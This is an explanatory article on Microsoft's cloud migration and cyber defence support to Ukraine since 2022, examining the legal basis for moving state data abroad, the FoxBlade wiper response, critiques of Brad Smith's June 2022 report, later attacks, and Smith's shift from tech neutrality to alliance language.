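# Microsoft's cloud and cyber support to Ukraine and how Brad Smith described it

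## What did Microsoft do for Ukraine?

Microsoft has given Ukraine free technology and technical help since Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. Its engineers helped the Ukrainian government move data to data centres elsewhere in Europe. Its security analysts tracked Russian hackers and helped protect Ukrainian computers from them. The company also supported aid organisations, refugees and war crimes investigators. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and vice chair, has been its main public voice on this work. In *Defending Ukraine*, a Microsoft report published on 22 June 2022, he drew lessons from the war for other governments.

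Much of this story concerns where a government keeps its computers. On-premises servers are computers that an organisation keeps in its own buildings. A ministry that uses them controls who can access them, but its staff must keep them secure, and a missile that hits the building can destroy the data. The public cloud is computing and storage that a company rents out from its own data centres, which many customers share. Customers reach their data over the internet and need not know which building holds it, but they give up control of the machines to the company.

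Smith wrote that a week before the invasion, the Ukrainian government ran entirely on servers in its own buildings. Tom Burt, the Microsoft vice president for customer security, was a little less absolute, saying in an interview for NPR's *A digital conflict between Russia and Ukraine rages on behind the scenes* that very few Ukrainian organisations used the cloud.

### The legal basis for moving the data

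Smith described a longstanding data protection law that barred Ukrainian government authorities from storing or processing data in the public cloud. The explicit ban, however, took effect only on 15 December 2021, ten weeks before the invasion. Baker McKenzie (2021) explained that parliament had added a sentence to the personal data law that forbade processing protected personal data in clouds or data centres outside Ukraine. The law firm thought parliament had probably meant to cover only the data in the state's public registers and had included everyone else's through loose drafting. Parliament voted to withdraw the sentence the day after it took effect, but its speaker had still not signed the repeal by 17 January 2022. Older rules may have had much the same effect on state bodies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also described a pre-war requirement to keep certain government data on servers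 inside Ukraine.

On 17 February 2022, Ukraine's parliament passed the Law on Cloud Services with 232 votes in favour. The bill dated from December 2019, as the European Business Association noted in *EBA welcomes the adoption of the Law on Cloud Services* (2022), so it was not an emergency measure. According to both Smith and Amazon, the vote allowed government data to move from on-premises servers to the public cloud, which in effect let Ukraine evacuate its data to other European countries.

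The Ukrainian parliament's statute *Про хмарні послуги* ("On Cloud Services") supports that only in part. Its closing provisions delete the offending sentence from the personal data law, but Article 11 bars public bodies from using clouds or data centres abroad to process state secrets, restricted official information or the registers that the state keeps by law. Parliament also set the act to take effect six months after publication. The official newspaper printed it on 16 March 2022, so it came into force on 16 September and did not apply during the ten weeks that Smith was writing about. Without further action by parliament, the act would from September have kept out of foreign data centres the registers that a state under bombardment would most want to save.

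Victor Zhora, then a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official who dealt with the problem, gives an account that fits the statute better than Smith's. He told AFCEA, an American association for military communications, that a cruise missile hit a data centre on 1 March 2022. (Smith also mentions an early missile strike on a government data centre, without a date.) The Ukrainians loaded servers into containers on trucks, which made them harder to hit and quick to drive away. But the data still had to stay online, where hackers could reach it. The solution was to use the cloud, which was still illegal at that point, nearly two weeks after the vote.

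Two wartime measures in March let Ukraine move state data abroad. On 12 March, cabinet Resolution 263 allowed state and local authorities to put their information systems in clouds outside Ukraine, as Transparency International Ukraine noted in *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*. Three days later the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, passed *Про внесення змін до деяких законів України щодо забезпечення функціонування інформаційно-комунікаційних систем*, a set of amendments to keep the state's information systems running. In February parliament had forbidden storing public registers and other state data in data centres abroad. The amendments allow it during martial law and for six months afterwards, and also let officials send encrypted copies on physical drives to Ukrainian embassies.

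This second law was published in the official newspaper on 30 June and took effect the next day, nine days after Smith's report came out. The government therefore seems to have relied mainly on the cabinet's resolution for the move that Smith described. A cabinet resolution ranks below an act of parliament, so it is debatable whether it could lawfully override a statutory limit on personal data. However, missiles were hitting data centres, so it is understandable that the government did not wait for the law.

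Koverznev, Ponomarov and Ivanov read Article 11 the same way in *Legal Regulation of the Cloud Services Market of Ukraine* (2024) and treat the later permissions as exceptions forced by the war. They worry about getting the data back and want penalties for officials who fail to return it to Ukraine once martial law ends. In February 2025, however, the government adopted rules that let state registers stay in data centres abroad after the war (dev.ua, *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*, 2025).

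### The move itself

Mykhailo Fedorov's Ministry of Digital Transformation and more than 90 chief digital transformation officers across the government handled the Ukrainian side of the work. According to Smith, they and Microsoft transferred many of the central government's most important operations and data within ten weeks. By June the effort had reached 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned enterprises.

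Smith gave a different count in a London speech around the hundredth day of the war. Channel Futures' *Microsoft Creating a Front Line to Help Ukrainian Government* reports him saying that Microsoft had moved 16 of the 17 ministries. The two counts differ on how many ministries Ukraine had, and "reached" is a looser word than "moved". Burt was more careful, telling NPR that Microsoft was working to move agencies to the cloud completely, "at least as a backup means of operating" in case hackers got into their own servers. GigaLaw's *Ukrainian Government Officials Start Storing Data Outside Country* reports that in June 2022 a Ukrainian deputy minister, George Dubinskiy, spoke of about 150 registries, "or backup copies of them", that had gone abroad or were still under discussion. The safest reading is that by early summer most ministries had at least a working copy of some of their data in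 Microsoft's cloud, but it is unclear how many ran from there day to day.

*Digital fortress*, Microsoft's own account, describes in detail the transfer of data to its cloud from Kherson National Technical University, in a southern city that Russian forces occupied in the first days of the war. An employee of the IT department passed through checkpoints every day to reach the main building, where an unexploded missile lay under the windows, and carried out system keys on portable drives. Most of the copying happened at night. One evening the connection fell to 10 megabits per second because the local internet providers, by then under Russian control, capped the speed of each connection. They had not capped the number of connections, so one of the people doing the work wrote scripts that split the data into thousands of fragments and sent them in parallel. Microsoft (2026) puts the university's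 data at more than 20 terabytes, which would have taken about six months to send over a single connection at that speed.

Amazon did similar work at the same time. AWS staff met Ukrainian officials on the day of the invasion, and by that weekend they had brought in Snowballs, rugged devices for securing data and moving it to the cloud. AWS says the data came to more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes), from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies. An earlier version of this account, which Ukrinform quoted in *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud*, listed 27 ministries instead of 42 authorities, so any company's count of ministries deserves some caution. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, judged Amazon's part in the data evacuation crucial, but it placed the evacuation shortly before the invasion, which does not fit Amazon's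 dates.

### Defending the computers that stayed behind

Copying data abroad did not protect the office computers still running in Ukraine, and Russia's hackers attacked those with wipers, malware that destroys the data on a computer and often leaves it unable to start. The hackers typically get into a network, often by tricking someone with a phishing email, then plant the wiper and spread it to other machines on the network, which may serve a whole ministry.

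On 23 February 2022, the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center (MSTIC), which tracks state-backed hackers, detected a new wiper in Ukraine. Burt put the detection at about ten hours before the invasion. Microsoft named the wiper FoxBlade, though it is also known as HermeticWiper. The company traces it to a group associated with Russian military intelligence that most of the security industry calls Sandworm. The same group had launched NotPetya, the malware that spread from Ukraine across the world in 2017. Accounts of FoxBlade's reach differ, mostly because they count different things. In the June report, Smith gave a figure of 19 government and critical infrastructure organisations. Burt spoke of 300 systems, and in London Smith spoke of more than 300 targets, presumably the same systems.

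Smith described the response five days after the attack in a blog post, *Digital technology and the war in Ukraine*. Microsoft immediately told the Ukrainian government about the malware and advised it on how to stop it. Within three hours of discovering FoxBlade, the company had written signatures for it and added them to Defender, its anti-malware software. A signature is a description of a piece of malware, exact enough for security software to recognise it. Defender is a form of endpoint protection, which is security software that runs on individual computers. It updates over the internet, so a signature written at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle could soon reach a computer in Kyiv.

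Releasing a signature quickly could protect computers that FoxBlade had not yet reached, but not those it had already wiped. Smith credited signatures only with halting malware that might have spread widely through organisations' networks. In the days after the attack, Microsoft also warned Ukrainian officials about other targets, including military institutions, and shared information with NATO and American officials.

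Microsoft receives 24 trillion signals a day from devices and cloud services around the world, and its analysts search them for anything unusual. At the start of the war it could see very little inside Ukraine, according to Burt, because so few organisations there used the cloud, where Microsoft sees most. As agencies moved their files to the cloud to protect them from missiles, Microsoft could also detect more of what the hackers were doing and watch over the agencies more easily.

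Smith named two further measures as the most important in which Microsoft took a direct part. One used technology that the company had acquired from RiskIQ, a security firm, to map the devices through which an attacker might get into an organisation. The map included the devices that are easiest to attack, those lacking a patch, or software fix, for a known flaw. Microsoft gave this information to the Ukrainian government free of charge. Ukrainian network defenders were responsible for the slower work of patching the devices, with support from CERT-UA, the government's computer emergency team.

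The other, more unusual measure is controlled folder access, a Defender feature that lets only trusted programs change files in protected folders. Signatures work only after somebody has found and described the malware, but controlled folder access can stop a previously unseen wiper from overwriting documents because the wiper is not on the trusted list. It can also block harmless programs that Defender does not recognise.

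Normally an organisation's own administrators would switch the feature on, device by device if necessary, but this was difficult and possibly dangerous in a country under attack. The Ukrainian government therefore authorised Microsoft, "through special legal measures", to switch it on remotely on devices throughout the government and across the country. Little public information is available about this arrangement. Smith did not identify the legal measures or say how many devices were involved or whether their owners could refuse. The measures are not in the February or March cloud laws, where the closest provision lets state bodies hire foreign cloud companies to administer their registers.

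The main example of artificial intelligence in the account is from March 2022, when Sandworm aimed a wiper at a shipping company in Lviv, in western Ukraine. One of the company's systems was running Defender with its cloud protection switched on. With this setting, Defender combines several machine learning models to classify a suspicious file, using signals from the customer's network and from the cloud. The models have learned from past examples to tell malicious software from harmless software. They blocked the wiper the first time it appeared, without any human involvement in the decision.

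Three hours had passed between the discovery of FoxBlade and a signature for it, but machine learning removed that wait in Lviv. Smith was fairly restrained about it, writing that detection at this level could not yet work outside cloud services and that advances in AI were only "starting to augment" the company's protection. He gave no figures for how often the models caught or missed a wiper. The Lviv case shows that the method could work under real attack, but much more evidence is needed to support the report's bigger claim that Ukraine's defences as a whole proved stronger than Russia's attacks.

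### What the help was worth

Microsoft has given several figures for the value of its support. They are easy to misread because they combine services already delivered with services promised, and cloud computing for the state with other kinds of aid.

In June 2022, Smith reported that Microsoft had committed $107 million of free technology services to the Ukrainian government's move to the cloud. This was part of $239 million in financial and technology assistance to Ukraine. The remaining $132 million cannot all count as humanitarian aid, because the $239 million included support for businesses and nonprofits as well as refugees. Smith did not break down the total.

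On 3 November 2022, at a press conference with Fedorov in Lisbon, Smith promised free technology throughout 2023, which he valued at roughly $100 million. In Microsoft's announcement, *Extending our vital technology support for Ukraine*, he put the company's total support since the start of the war at more than $400 million. That total included the new promise, which leaves a little over $300 million for 2022, some of which paid for cybersecurity, humanitarian work and help for organisations looking into war crimes. These figures are the company's own valuations of its services, which may have cost Microsoft a good deal less to provide.

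Microsoft has renewed the promise several times since. In November 2023 Fedorov announced another free year for all government bodies, including schools, hospitals and the military. In January 2025 the digital ministry announced free services until the end of that year. On 26 June 2026 Microsoft extended them through the end of 2027 and put its total support since 2022 at more than $700 million. It did not give a separate value for the extension or make clear whether the total includes any of it.

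Ukrainian statements differ on the period the aid covers. Ostiller reports in *Minister*, a Kyiv Independent news item, that Fedorov gave a running total in November 2023, saying Microsoft had "so far" provided $540 million in free services, technical support, equipment and grants. But Volokita (2025), in *Microsoft to continue supporting Ukraine in 2025 by providing free cloud services*, quotes the ministry's press service as saying that the company gave more than $500 million "in 2023" and another $100 million in each of 2024 and 2025.

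The press service almost certainly meant that Microsoft had given more than $500 million in total by the end of 2023, not in 2023 alone. If it had given that much in 2023 alone, the $300 million or so for 2022 and $100 million for each of 2024 and 2025 would have taken its support past $1 billion by the end of 2025. Six months later, Microsoft put the total at more than $700 million. Fedorov's $540 million fits that figure if it covers all support up to late 2023, because adding $100 million for each of the next two years gives $740 million.

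## Do the claims of the June 2022 report hold up?

Microsoft drew five conclusions from the first four months of the war. Most countries that face a military invasion now need to be able to move their data and digital operations abroad. Ukraine's cyber defences have proved stronger than Russia's cyberattacks. Russian intelligence agencies have stepped up their spying on Ukraine's allies. Russia also runs online propaganda campaigns, which the company calls cyber influence operations, to support the war. The fifth conclusion is a recommendation that democracies adopt a joint strategy to detect, defend against, disrupt and deter these threats.

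Brad Smith was right that the attacks were more widespread than many people realised at the time. By June, MSTIC had detected attempts to use eight destructive malware programs against 48 Ukrainian agencies and businesses, and attempts to break into 128 organisations in 42 other countries. Jon Bateman's *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a Ukrainian government count of 56 disruptive or destructive operations against Ukraine over the same four months. Bateman thinks this may be the largest series of separate destructive cyberattacks ever.

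### Spying and propaganda

Microsoft reported that Russian hackers succeeded in 29% of their attempts outside Ukraine, and that a quarter of those successes led to confirmed data theft. It did not publish the underlying counts, but applying the percentages to the 128 organisations targeted gives about 37 successful break-ins (0.29 × 128) and about 9 confirmed thefts (0.25 × 37), or about one theft for every 14 organisations.

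Microsoft warned that these figures probably understate Russia's success. Most of the victims used on-premises servers, where the company sees much less than in its own cloud. It could miss a break-in, or detect one but miss the theft that followed. Nine is therefore a minimum for thefts. The 29% is harder to correct because Microsoft would have missed failed attempts as well as successful ones. Still, hackers who got in and stayed hidden are presumably the hardest to count.

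Some careful readers have misread these numbers. In a July 2022 critique of the report for the Modern War Institute, Erica Lonergan and Maggie Smith of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point took one in 14 as the share of Russian spying operations that achieved their objectives, treating a minimum as an estimate. They also warned that Microsoft had not explained how it got the number or how much Russian activity it could see. *Cybersecurity experts question Microsoft’s Ukraine report*, a CyberScoop article based on interviews with a dozen specialists, wrongly applies the 29% to intrusions aimed at Ukraine, when it covers only other countries. Microsoft gave no success rate for attacks on Ukraine, so the 29% does not show that Ukrainian defences stopped seven attacks in ten.

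The broader conclusion about spying is well supported. Bateman concluded from numerous reports by Western governments and security firms that Russian operations against Western targets had held steady or increased since the invasion. Microsoft also hinted that the cloud kept spies out. MSTIC had detected no Russian intrusions in Estonia, which had adopted cloud services, while Latvia and Lithuania accounted for 14% of the Russian intrusions it detected outside Ukraine. This is weak evidence, since the three countries may differ in many ways besides where they keep their data.

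To track propaganda, Microsoft measured the share of all news traffic that went to sites the Russian state controls or sponsors. This share rose by 216% in Ukraine and 82% in the United States around the start of the war. The report is unclear about how long the rise lasted. According to the main text, the share had fallen back to pre-February levels in both countries, but according to captions beside the graphs, it was still above the pre-war level.

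Lonergan and Maggie Smith objected that high traffic does not show whether anyone changed their mind. After a year of war, the German research institute SWP judged that Russian campaigns aimed at Ukrainians and Westerners had fallen "on deaf ears". In *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, the Washington think tank CSIS credits Russia with more success in Africa and the rest of the Global South.

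This uncertainty also affects the joint strategy, which deals mostly with propaganda because Microsoft thought work against it was less advanced than work against hacking. Microsoft wanted governments, companies and researchers to detect campaigns by pooling their data and to defend against them by strengthening local journalism and civic education. It also wanted these groups to disrupt campaigns by exposing them and cutting off their advertising income, and to deter them through international rules. Much of this sounds sensible, but it is hard to say what it would achieve without knowing how much harm the propaganda does.

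### Cyberattacks and missiles

The most disputed claim is that Russia coordinated its cyberattacks with missiles and troops. Microsoft wrote that in early March 2022 the Russian military "combined cyber and conventional weapons in assaulting a nuclear power plant". On 2 March, MSTIC identified a Russian group moving from machine to machine inside a nuclear power company's network. The next day, Russian forces attacked and occupied the company's largest plant.

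Thomas Rid, a cybersecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins University, told CyberScoop that the evidence did not back up the claim. The hackers had moved through the company's network, which does not mean they were in the plant or had used a weapon. Microsoft gave no sign that the hackers had disabled anything or that the soldiers had used what the hackers found. Lonergan and Maggie Smith added that attacking a site while your own hackers are in its network could ruin their operation, so the timing might even suggest a lack of coordination.

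Their main objection was that Microsoft listed six cases in which a physical attack followed a cyberattack, but not the cyberattacks that no physical attack followed or the physical attacks that came without a cyberattack. Both of those lists would be much longer, and without them it is impossible to tell whether a cyberattack made a physical attack any more likely. Chance alone would produce some matches. Russia had carried out 3,654 missile strikes by late June, according to data that Bateman cites. At about 30 a day, a missile could easily land in the same city as a hacked organisation within a few days of the hack.

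Bateman reviewed several of Microsoft's examples. He called both the nuclear case and the Vinnytsia case "inapt". In Vinnytsia, Russia fired eight cruise missiles at the airport two days after hackers got into a government network. Neither intrusion seems to have disabled anything. The Vinnytsia hackers might have been gathering intelligence for the missile crews, but they would hardly have needed to, since satellite images clearly showed the airport's control towers. The best candidate for coordination was Dnipro on 11 March, when hackers launched a destructive attack on a government agency on the day of the first major air strikes on the city. Bateman considered this strong evidence, although he thought the coordination did Russia little good.

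Microsoft also compared the provinces with the most hacking to those with the heaviest fighting. By Bateman's count, the two matched (both high or both low) in 15 of 24 provinces. Coin flips would produce at least that many matches about 15% of the time. The evidence is even weaker because provinces with big cities have more targets for both hackers and missiles.

The best evidence for coordination is an attack that the June report does not mention. An hour before Russian troops crossed the border, Russian military intelligence disabled thousands of modems in Ukraine that used the satellite network of Viasat, an American company whose customers included the Ukrainian military. Experts still disagree about whether this hampered the Ukrainian military.

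The same attack cut off tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe, which contradicts Microsoft's statement that Russia's destructive cyberattacks "have been confined to Ukrainian territory". The claim was more defensible when Microsoft limited it to wipers, but in December 2025 Sandworm aimed a new wiper at Poland's energy system, according to an investigation by the security firm ESET described in ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026).

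CSIS examined 47 Russian cyber incidents between November 2021 and May 2022 and could not substantiate claims of significant coordination. Only four of the incidents had military targets. Some of the data came from Microsoft, so the study is not a fully independent check. The small number of military targets also does not rule out coordination against railways or power stations. Still, Microsoft's own researchers have been more cautious elsewhere. Foreign Policy's *Digital Front Lines*, which uses their data, infers coordination from shared targets and timing but acknowledges that "we cannot know specific communications" between the Russian military and its hackers.

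### Thin sourcing

Several of the specialists who spoke to CyberScoop complained that they could not check Microsoft's work. Christopher Paul of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, called the source citations "thin to nonexistent". Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at SentinelOne, objected that Microsoft had tied particular attacks to three Russian intelligence agencies without explaining how. Even the best analysts find such links difficult to establish. (SentinelOne competes with Microsoft in endpoint protection.)

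A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company stood by its findings and had wanted to reach policymakers and others who are "not always steeped in technical details". This is a good reason to write plainly, but Microsoft could have put its evidence in a technical appendix, so it was predictable that critics would complain they couldn't trust the report. Their complaints concern what outsiders can verify and do not show that the findings are wrong. Rid himself had "the highest respect" for MSTIC's investigations and found it strange that the report did not reflect their quality.

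### Did the defences hold?

Brad Smith's central claim was that cyber defences had "withstood attacks far more often than they have failed". Even critics of the report accept something close to this. Lonergan and Maggie Smith called it a much-needed reality check for commentators who think attackers have an overwhelming advantage in cyberspace. They cited earlier research that found serious cyberattacks take a lot of resources and tend to have unreliable, short-lived effects. In CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine*, James Lewis wrote that Russia had limited success primarily because Ukrainian defences were better than expected.

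Microsoft did not say how many attacks had failed or what counted as withstanding one. Bateman quotes another Microsoft statement, that Russia permanently destroyed files on hundreds of systems across dozens of Ukrainian organisations. If Russia had targeted only about 48 organisations, a large share of them must have lost data. The claim makes more sense if Microsoft counted it as a successful defence when an organisation lost some files but kept working. That standard is reasonable, but lower than many readers would assume.

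It is also hard to separate the effect of strong defences from that of weak attacks. Microsoft's data show 22 organisations facing destructive attacks in the first week of the war, then about three attacks a week for the next five weeks, and one a week by mid-April. Bateman thinks Russia used up its stock of malware and was slow to replace it. He rates this shortage as highly important, along with the help from security companies and the structure of Ukraine's internet, which had no single network whose loss would cripple the country.

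The move to Microsoft's cloud can explain only part of Ukraine's resilience, because it took ten weeks and Russia's heaviest wave of cyberattacks came at the very start of the war. Bateman rates the move as highly important but probably not decisive, partly because it was so gradual. Endpoint protection is a more likely explanation for the early days, since Microsoft could send out a new signature within hours, but outsiders can't easily measure its effect.

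### The case against sovereign data centres

Some governments have been gathering their data in "sovereign" data centres, which are locally controlled and inside the country's borders. Smith wrote that this has some appeal in peacetime, but that a country at war needs to move its data abroad quickly and keep using it from there. Microsoft sells a way to do this, and Guerrero-Saade told CyberScoop that the company seemed to be turning technical research into "a strange lobbying opportunity". Bateman noted that technology companies have market incentives to portray their help to Ukraine as successful and essential.

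Microsoft did reuse the passage in sales material. *Deploying digital operations to protect national security*, a 2023 paper aimed at Australia's defence forces, repeats it almost word for word and adds that "Sovereignty doesn't necessarily equal security". The paper also presents the move to the cloud as the only reason Russian attacks on Ukraine had limited impact, whereas Smith had called it "one reason" in June 2022.

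Microsoft's commercial interest is a good reason to check its conclusion, but doesn't make it false. A missile can destroy a ministry's only copy of its data, and people with nothing to sell have reported strikes on data centres. Komersant Ukrainian's *A key data center has been damaged* reports that a missile attack damaged one of Kyiv's main data centres on 2 July 2026. Russian drones hit two more in September 2026, according to Team 4 Ukraine's *Kyberválka na Ukrajině, září 2026* (2026). The September strikes also cut off customers of several internet providers, and a copy of the data abroad is of little use to people who cannot get online.

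The commercial interest matters more for what Smith left out. Missile strikes are a reason to keep copies of data abroad, but not necessarily in a company's cloud. Ukraine's law of March 2022 also let officials keep encrypted copies in embassies. Smith did not compare the public cloud with alternatives like this, or discuss the risk of relying on a foreign company that might withdraw its services.

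Other countries might not get the same help, either. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) lists the level of outside support for Ukraine among the factors that may not apply elsewhere. Bateman asks whether Western technology companies would be as willing to help Taiwan in a war with China, where their commercial stakes could be quite different.

### Later attacks on Ukrainian systems

Hackers have had bigger successes in Ukraine since the report came out. In *SSSCIP chief*, an interview published by Estonia's state cyber agency, RIA, the head of its Ukrainian counterpart said that destructive Russian attacks had hit at least 11 internet providers in 2023. They culminated that December in an attack on Kyivstar, the country's largest telecom operator. But RIA's *Ukraine war* credits defenders with thwarting Sandworm's attacks on energy and water infrastructure in spring 2024.

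On 19 December 2024, hackers attacked nearly 60 Ukrainian state databases, including the registers of births, marriages, deaths and property. Officials had to record births and deaths on paper. The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack* identifies a group linked to Russian military intelligence as a suspect. Most property deals were on hold until the last critical registers came back on 20 January 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine*, a legal briefing on the attack.

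The data seem to have survived. In Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*, the justice minister, Olha Stefanishyna, says none were lost. But in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians deleted one of Ukraine's most restricted registers in recent cyberattack* (2024), Maliuska, a former justice minister, says the hackers both stole and destroyed data, though the ministry had numerous backups. The hacker group XakNet claimed to have also destroyed backups on servers in Poland, and the Kyiv Independent quotes it mocking Ukraine for keeping government data abroad.

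Officials have not published a detailed analysis, and it is unclear whether the registers were running in the cloud or on servers in Ukraine, and where the surviving backups were. If the backups were abroad, the attack supports Smith's advice to disperse data. If the hackers did reach the copies in Poland, it shows that distance protects data from missiles but not from an intruder with the right passwords. In either case, the backups did not keep the services running, which was half of what Smith said a country at war needs.

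Defences can fail seriously once and still succeed far more often than they fail. But that failure also shows that counting successes and failures is a poor way to judge them, because stopping dozens of minor attacks may matter less to Ukrainians than being unable to buy or sell a home for a month. Smith warned in 2022 against declaring "a premature victory". Chiu (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s State-Run Postal Service Ukrposhta Hacked Overnight* that a hack in June 2026 caused malfunctions at Ukrposhta, the state postal service. In November 2026, according to nra.lv's *Kiberuzbrukumi gan Krievijā, gan Ukrainā izraisījuši milzu haosu* (2026), hackers got into Ukraine's official air-raid app and users received false warnings of radiation and street fighting.

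## How did Smith and Microsoft describe the company's part in the war?

Five years before the invasion, Brad Smith wanted technology companies to stay neutral when governments attacked each other online. He presented the idea on 14 February 2017 at the RSA computer security conference in San Francisco and in a Microsoft blog post, *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017). Smith proposed a digital, peacetime counterpart to the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in wartime. Governments would promise not to hack companies or critical infrastructure, and would report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling them.

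Smith gave technology companies a role like that of the Red Cross. He said the industry should act as "a neutral Digital Switzerland" that protects customers everywhere and never helps to attack them, a policy he summed up as "100 percent defense and zero percent offense". *Searching for that neutral digital Switzerland* (2017), an early commentary from the Internet Governance Project, described this neutrality as looking out for customers "regardless of the demands of governments". Smith went further that November when, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft’s Smith Adds Cyber Red Cross To His Digital Geneva Convention Call* (2017), he compared the companies to the medics of Solferino, the 1859 battle that inspired the Red Cross, and called for them to pledge that "we will not help any government attack anyone anywhere".

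The pledge that companies signed was narrower. Microsoft and 33 other companies adopted the Cybersecurity Tech Accord on 17 April 2018, as Smith announced in Microsoft's *34 companies stand up for cybersecurity with a tech accord* (2018). They promise to protect all customers, wherever they are and whether the attacker's motives are "criminal or geopolitical". But their promise not to help governments carry out attacks covers only attacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises", not on military targets, and the text does not use the word "neutral". Microsoft's *A joint pledge to protect everyone online* (2018) shortened the promise about attacks to "no offense".

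### From a company to an alliance

In his post of 28 February 2022, four days into the war, Smith called the invasion "tragic, unlawful and unjustified". He also stressed that "we are a company and not a government or a country". His point was that a company should consult governments, and he wrote that Microsoft was in "constant and close coordination" with the Ukrainian government, the European Union, the United States, NATO and the United Nations.

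The New York Times concluded that Microsoft's role was "not a neutral one". In an article that Low (2022) reposted as *How Microsoft Found Itself Fighting A Ground War In Ukraine*, David Sanger and colleagues compared Microsoft to Ford, which converted its production lines to make Sherman tanks in the Second World War. After Microsoft detected the FoxBlade malware, Tom Burt contacted Anne Neuberger, a cybersecurity adviser at the White House. Neuberger asked whether Microsoft would share details with Poland, the Baltic states and other European countries in case the malware spread, and made the introductions before midnight. Some Microsoft executives had also received security clearances and were joining secure calls for briefings by American and British agencies.

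The comparison with Ford fits how quickly a civilian business turned to the needs of a war. It fits the product less well, because Ford built weapons, while a description of FoxBlade mainly helps people block it. Ford was also supplying its own country's war effort, whereas Microsoft was helping a foreign government in a war the United States had not joined.

On 4 March, Microsoft suspended all new sales in Russia. This seems to have been at least partly a choice, because Smith announced it separately from the business that sanctions forced the company to stop. He wrote that Microsoft was "working in lockstep with" the American, British and EU authorities, and that "we stand with Ukraine" in calling for peace and respect for its sovereignty.

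Smith's language became more military that spring. He said in his London speech that the war's first shells had landed in cyberspace and that "we at Microsoft were the first to see them", according to Computer Weekly's *Nature of cyber war evolving in real time, says Microsoft president* (2022). GZERO Media's *Brad Smith*, a summary of a discussion at Davos, quotes him advising countries to "disperse your defensive assets", meaning things like a ministry's data. He told KING 5, a Seattle television station, that the front line between Ukraine and Russia "actually runs through Redmond, Washington", where Microsoft has its headquarters.

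Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft President* reports that Smith told the London audience "we are going to need to develop the offensive capabilities" to fight disinformation. He probably did not mean hacking, which was not among the June report's measures against propaganda. Still, the phrase was odd because he had promised zero percent offense.

The June report was a little more careful, now describing Microsoft's analysts as "among the first" to observe FoxBlade. But Smith also wrote that Ukraine's cyber defence relied on "a coalition of countries, companies, and NGOs", which put Microsoft on the same side of the war as governments. About a week later, in an interview for Bishop's *Microsoft’s president on turbulent times for the company, country and world* (2022), he doubted that any company had been "more involved in defending Ukraine than Microsoft", though he also credited competitors.

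By 3 November Microsoft was calling the coalition a "digital alliance of countries, companies and nonprofits", which its announcement said "must continue to stand strong". No treaty created this alliance, and Smith was announcing free services beside a Ukrainian minister, so some of the wording suited the occasion. But it was hardly a slip, because he used similar language for months and to very different audiences.

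### The argument from ownership

In the June report, Smith's main argument for this role is that companies own and operate part of cyberspace, unlike land, sea and air. He wrote that this gives them "a heightened responsibility" to use their best technology, and sometimes to take "extraordinary measures", to help defend a country from attack.

In 2017, Smith had pointed out that the private sector runs cyberspace and that civilians own the cables, data centres and laptops that governments attack. From this he concluded that companies should be neutral, yet in 2022 he used almost the same premise to argue that they should help defend a country. Ownership alone cannot support both conclusions. It explains why Microsoft was able to help, and perhaps why it could not avoid being involved, but not which side it should help. To justify choosing a side, Smith needed another premise, such as that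 Ukraine was the victim of an unlawful invasion, or simply that its government was a customer. He believed both, but the report's argument includes neither, so it gives little guidance on a war in which both sides are customers or it is unclear who started it.

The contrast with earlier wars is also overstated. Private companies owned ships, railways and factories in those wars too. Microsoft's role was more unusual in that it could change the settings on a government's computers within hours from another continent.

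Ownership also makes Microsoft responsible for flaws in its software. Todd Bishop, the interviewer, asked Smith whether such flaws had enabled some of Russia's attacks. Smith replied that the attacks in Ukraine had not relied on them and had typically begun with phishing. But one of the two measures he singled out in the June report was the map of unpatched devices, so he evidently thought software flaws mattered, though not necessarily Microsoft's.

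Smith's historical analogies suggest a role for Microsoft that his argument does not fully spell out. He opened the report with the first shots of earlier wars: the guns near Charleston in 1861, the pistol in Sarajevo in 1914 and the attack that the Nazis staged on a German radio station in 1939. In this comparison, FoxBlade takes the place of the gunfire, and Microsoft's analysts in Redmond are the witnesses. That is a modest, civilian role, but Microsoft also intervened, releasing an update against FoxBlade within three hours.

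Smith's comparison with wartime London implies a larger role for the company. The British government survived the bombing partly by moving its communications into the Cabinet War Rooms, an underground headquarters, and Ukraine's government similarly moved its data to the cloud. Smith did not mention that the British state controlled its own headquarters, whereas in this analogy Microsoft owns the equivalent.

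In the most revealing of his three analogies, Smith compared endpoint protection to radar in the Battle of Britain, "detecting malware attacks and directing defensive forces to thwart them". Radar was defensive, but it was also part of Britain's military air defences, and German aircraft bombed the radar stations in August 1940. A purely defensive system can therefore still be military. One important difference is that radar guided fighters to aircraft that they then shot down, while a malware signature only stops a program from running. But Smith also credited the move to the cloud with sustaining Ukraine's "civil and military operations", so he did not think the benefits were only civilian.

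In the report, Smith introduced the map of unpatched devices and the remote activation of controlled folder access with the words "In terms of Microsoft's direct participation", which could easily mislead a lawyer. In international humanitarian law, which limits whom and what may be attacked in an armed conflict, "direct participation in hostilities" means acts during which civilians lose their protection from attack. Smith was using ordinary language to separate the measures in which Microsoft itself took part from the rest of the defence, and he wrote of participation in "measures", not in hostilities. The phrase is not a legal admission, but it was a careless choice of words, especially from someone who used to be the company's top lawyer.

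### "No meaningful risk"

Later in 2022, Microsoft described its work in much less dramatic terms. The cybersecurity journalist Kim Zetter asked several companies about the risk that Russia might treat them as participants in the war. In *Security Firms Aiding Ukraine During War Could Be Considered Participants in Conflict*, Zetter quotes a Microsoft spokesperson, who wrote that the company had never taken part in "any offensive cyber action", which would violate the Tech Accord. The company therefore saw "no meaningful risk of blurring of the lines between government and civilian combatants". Burt added that its work with Ukraine was no different from its work for other customers.

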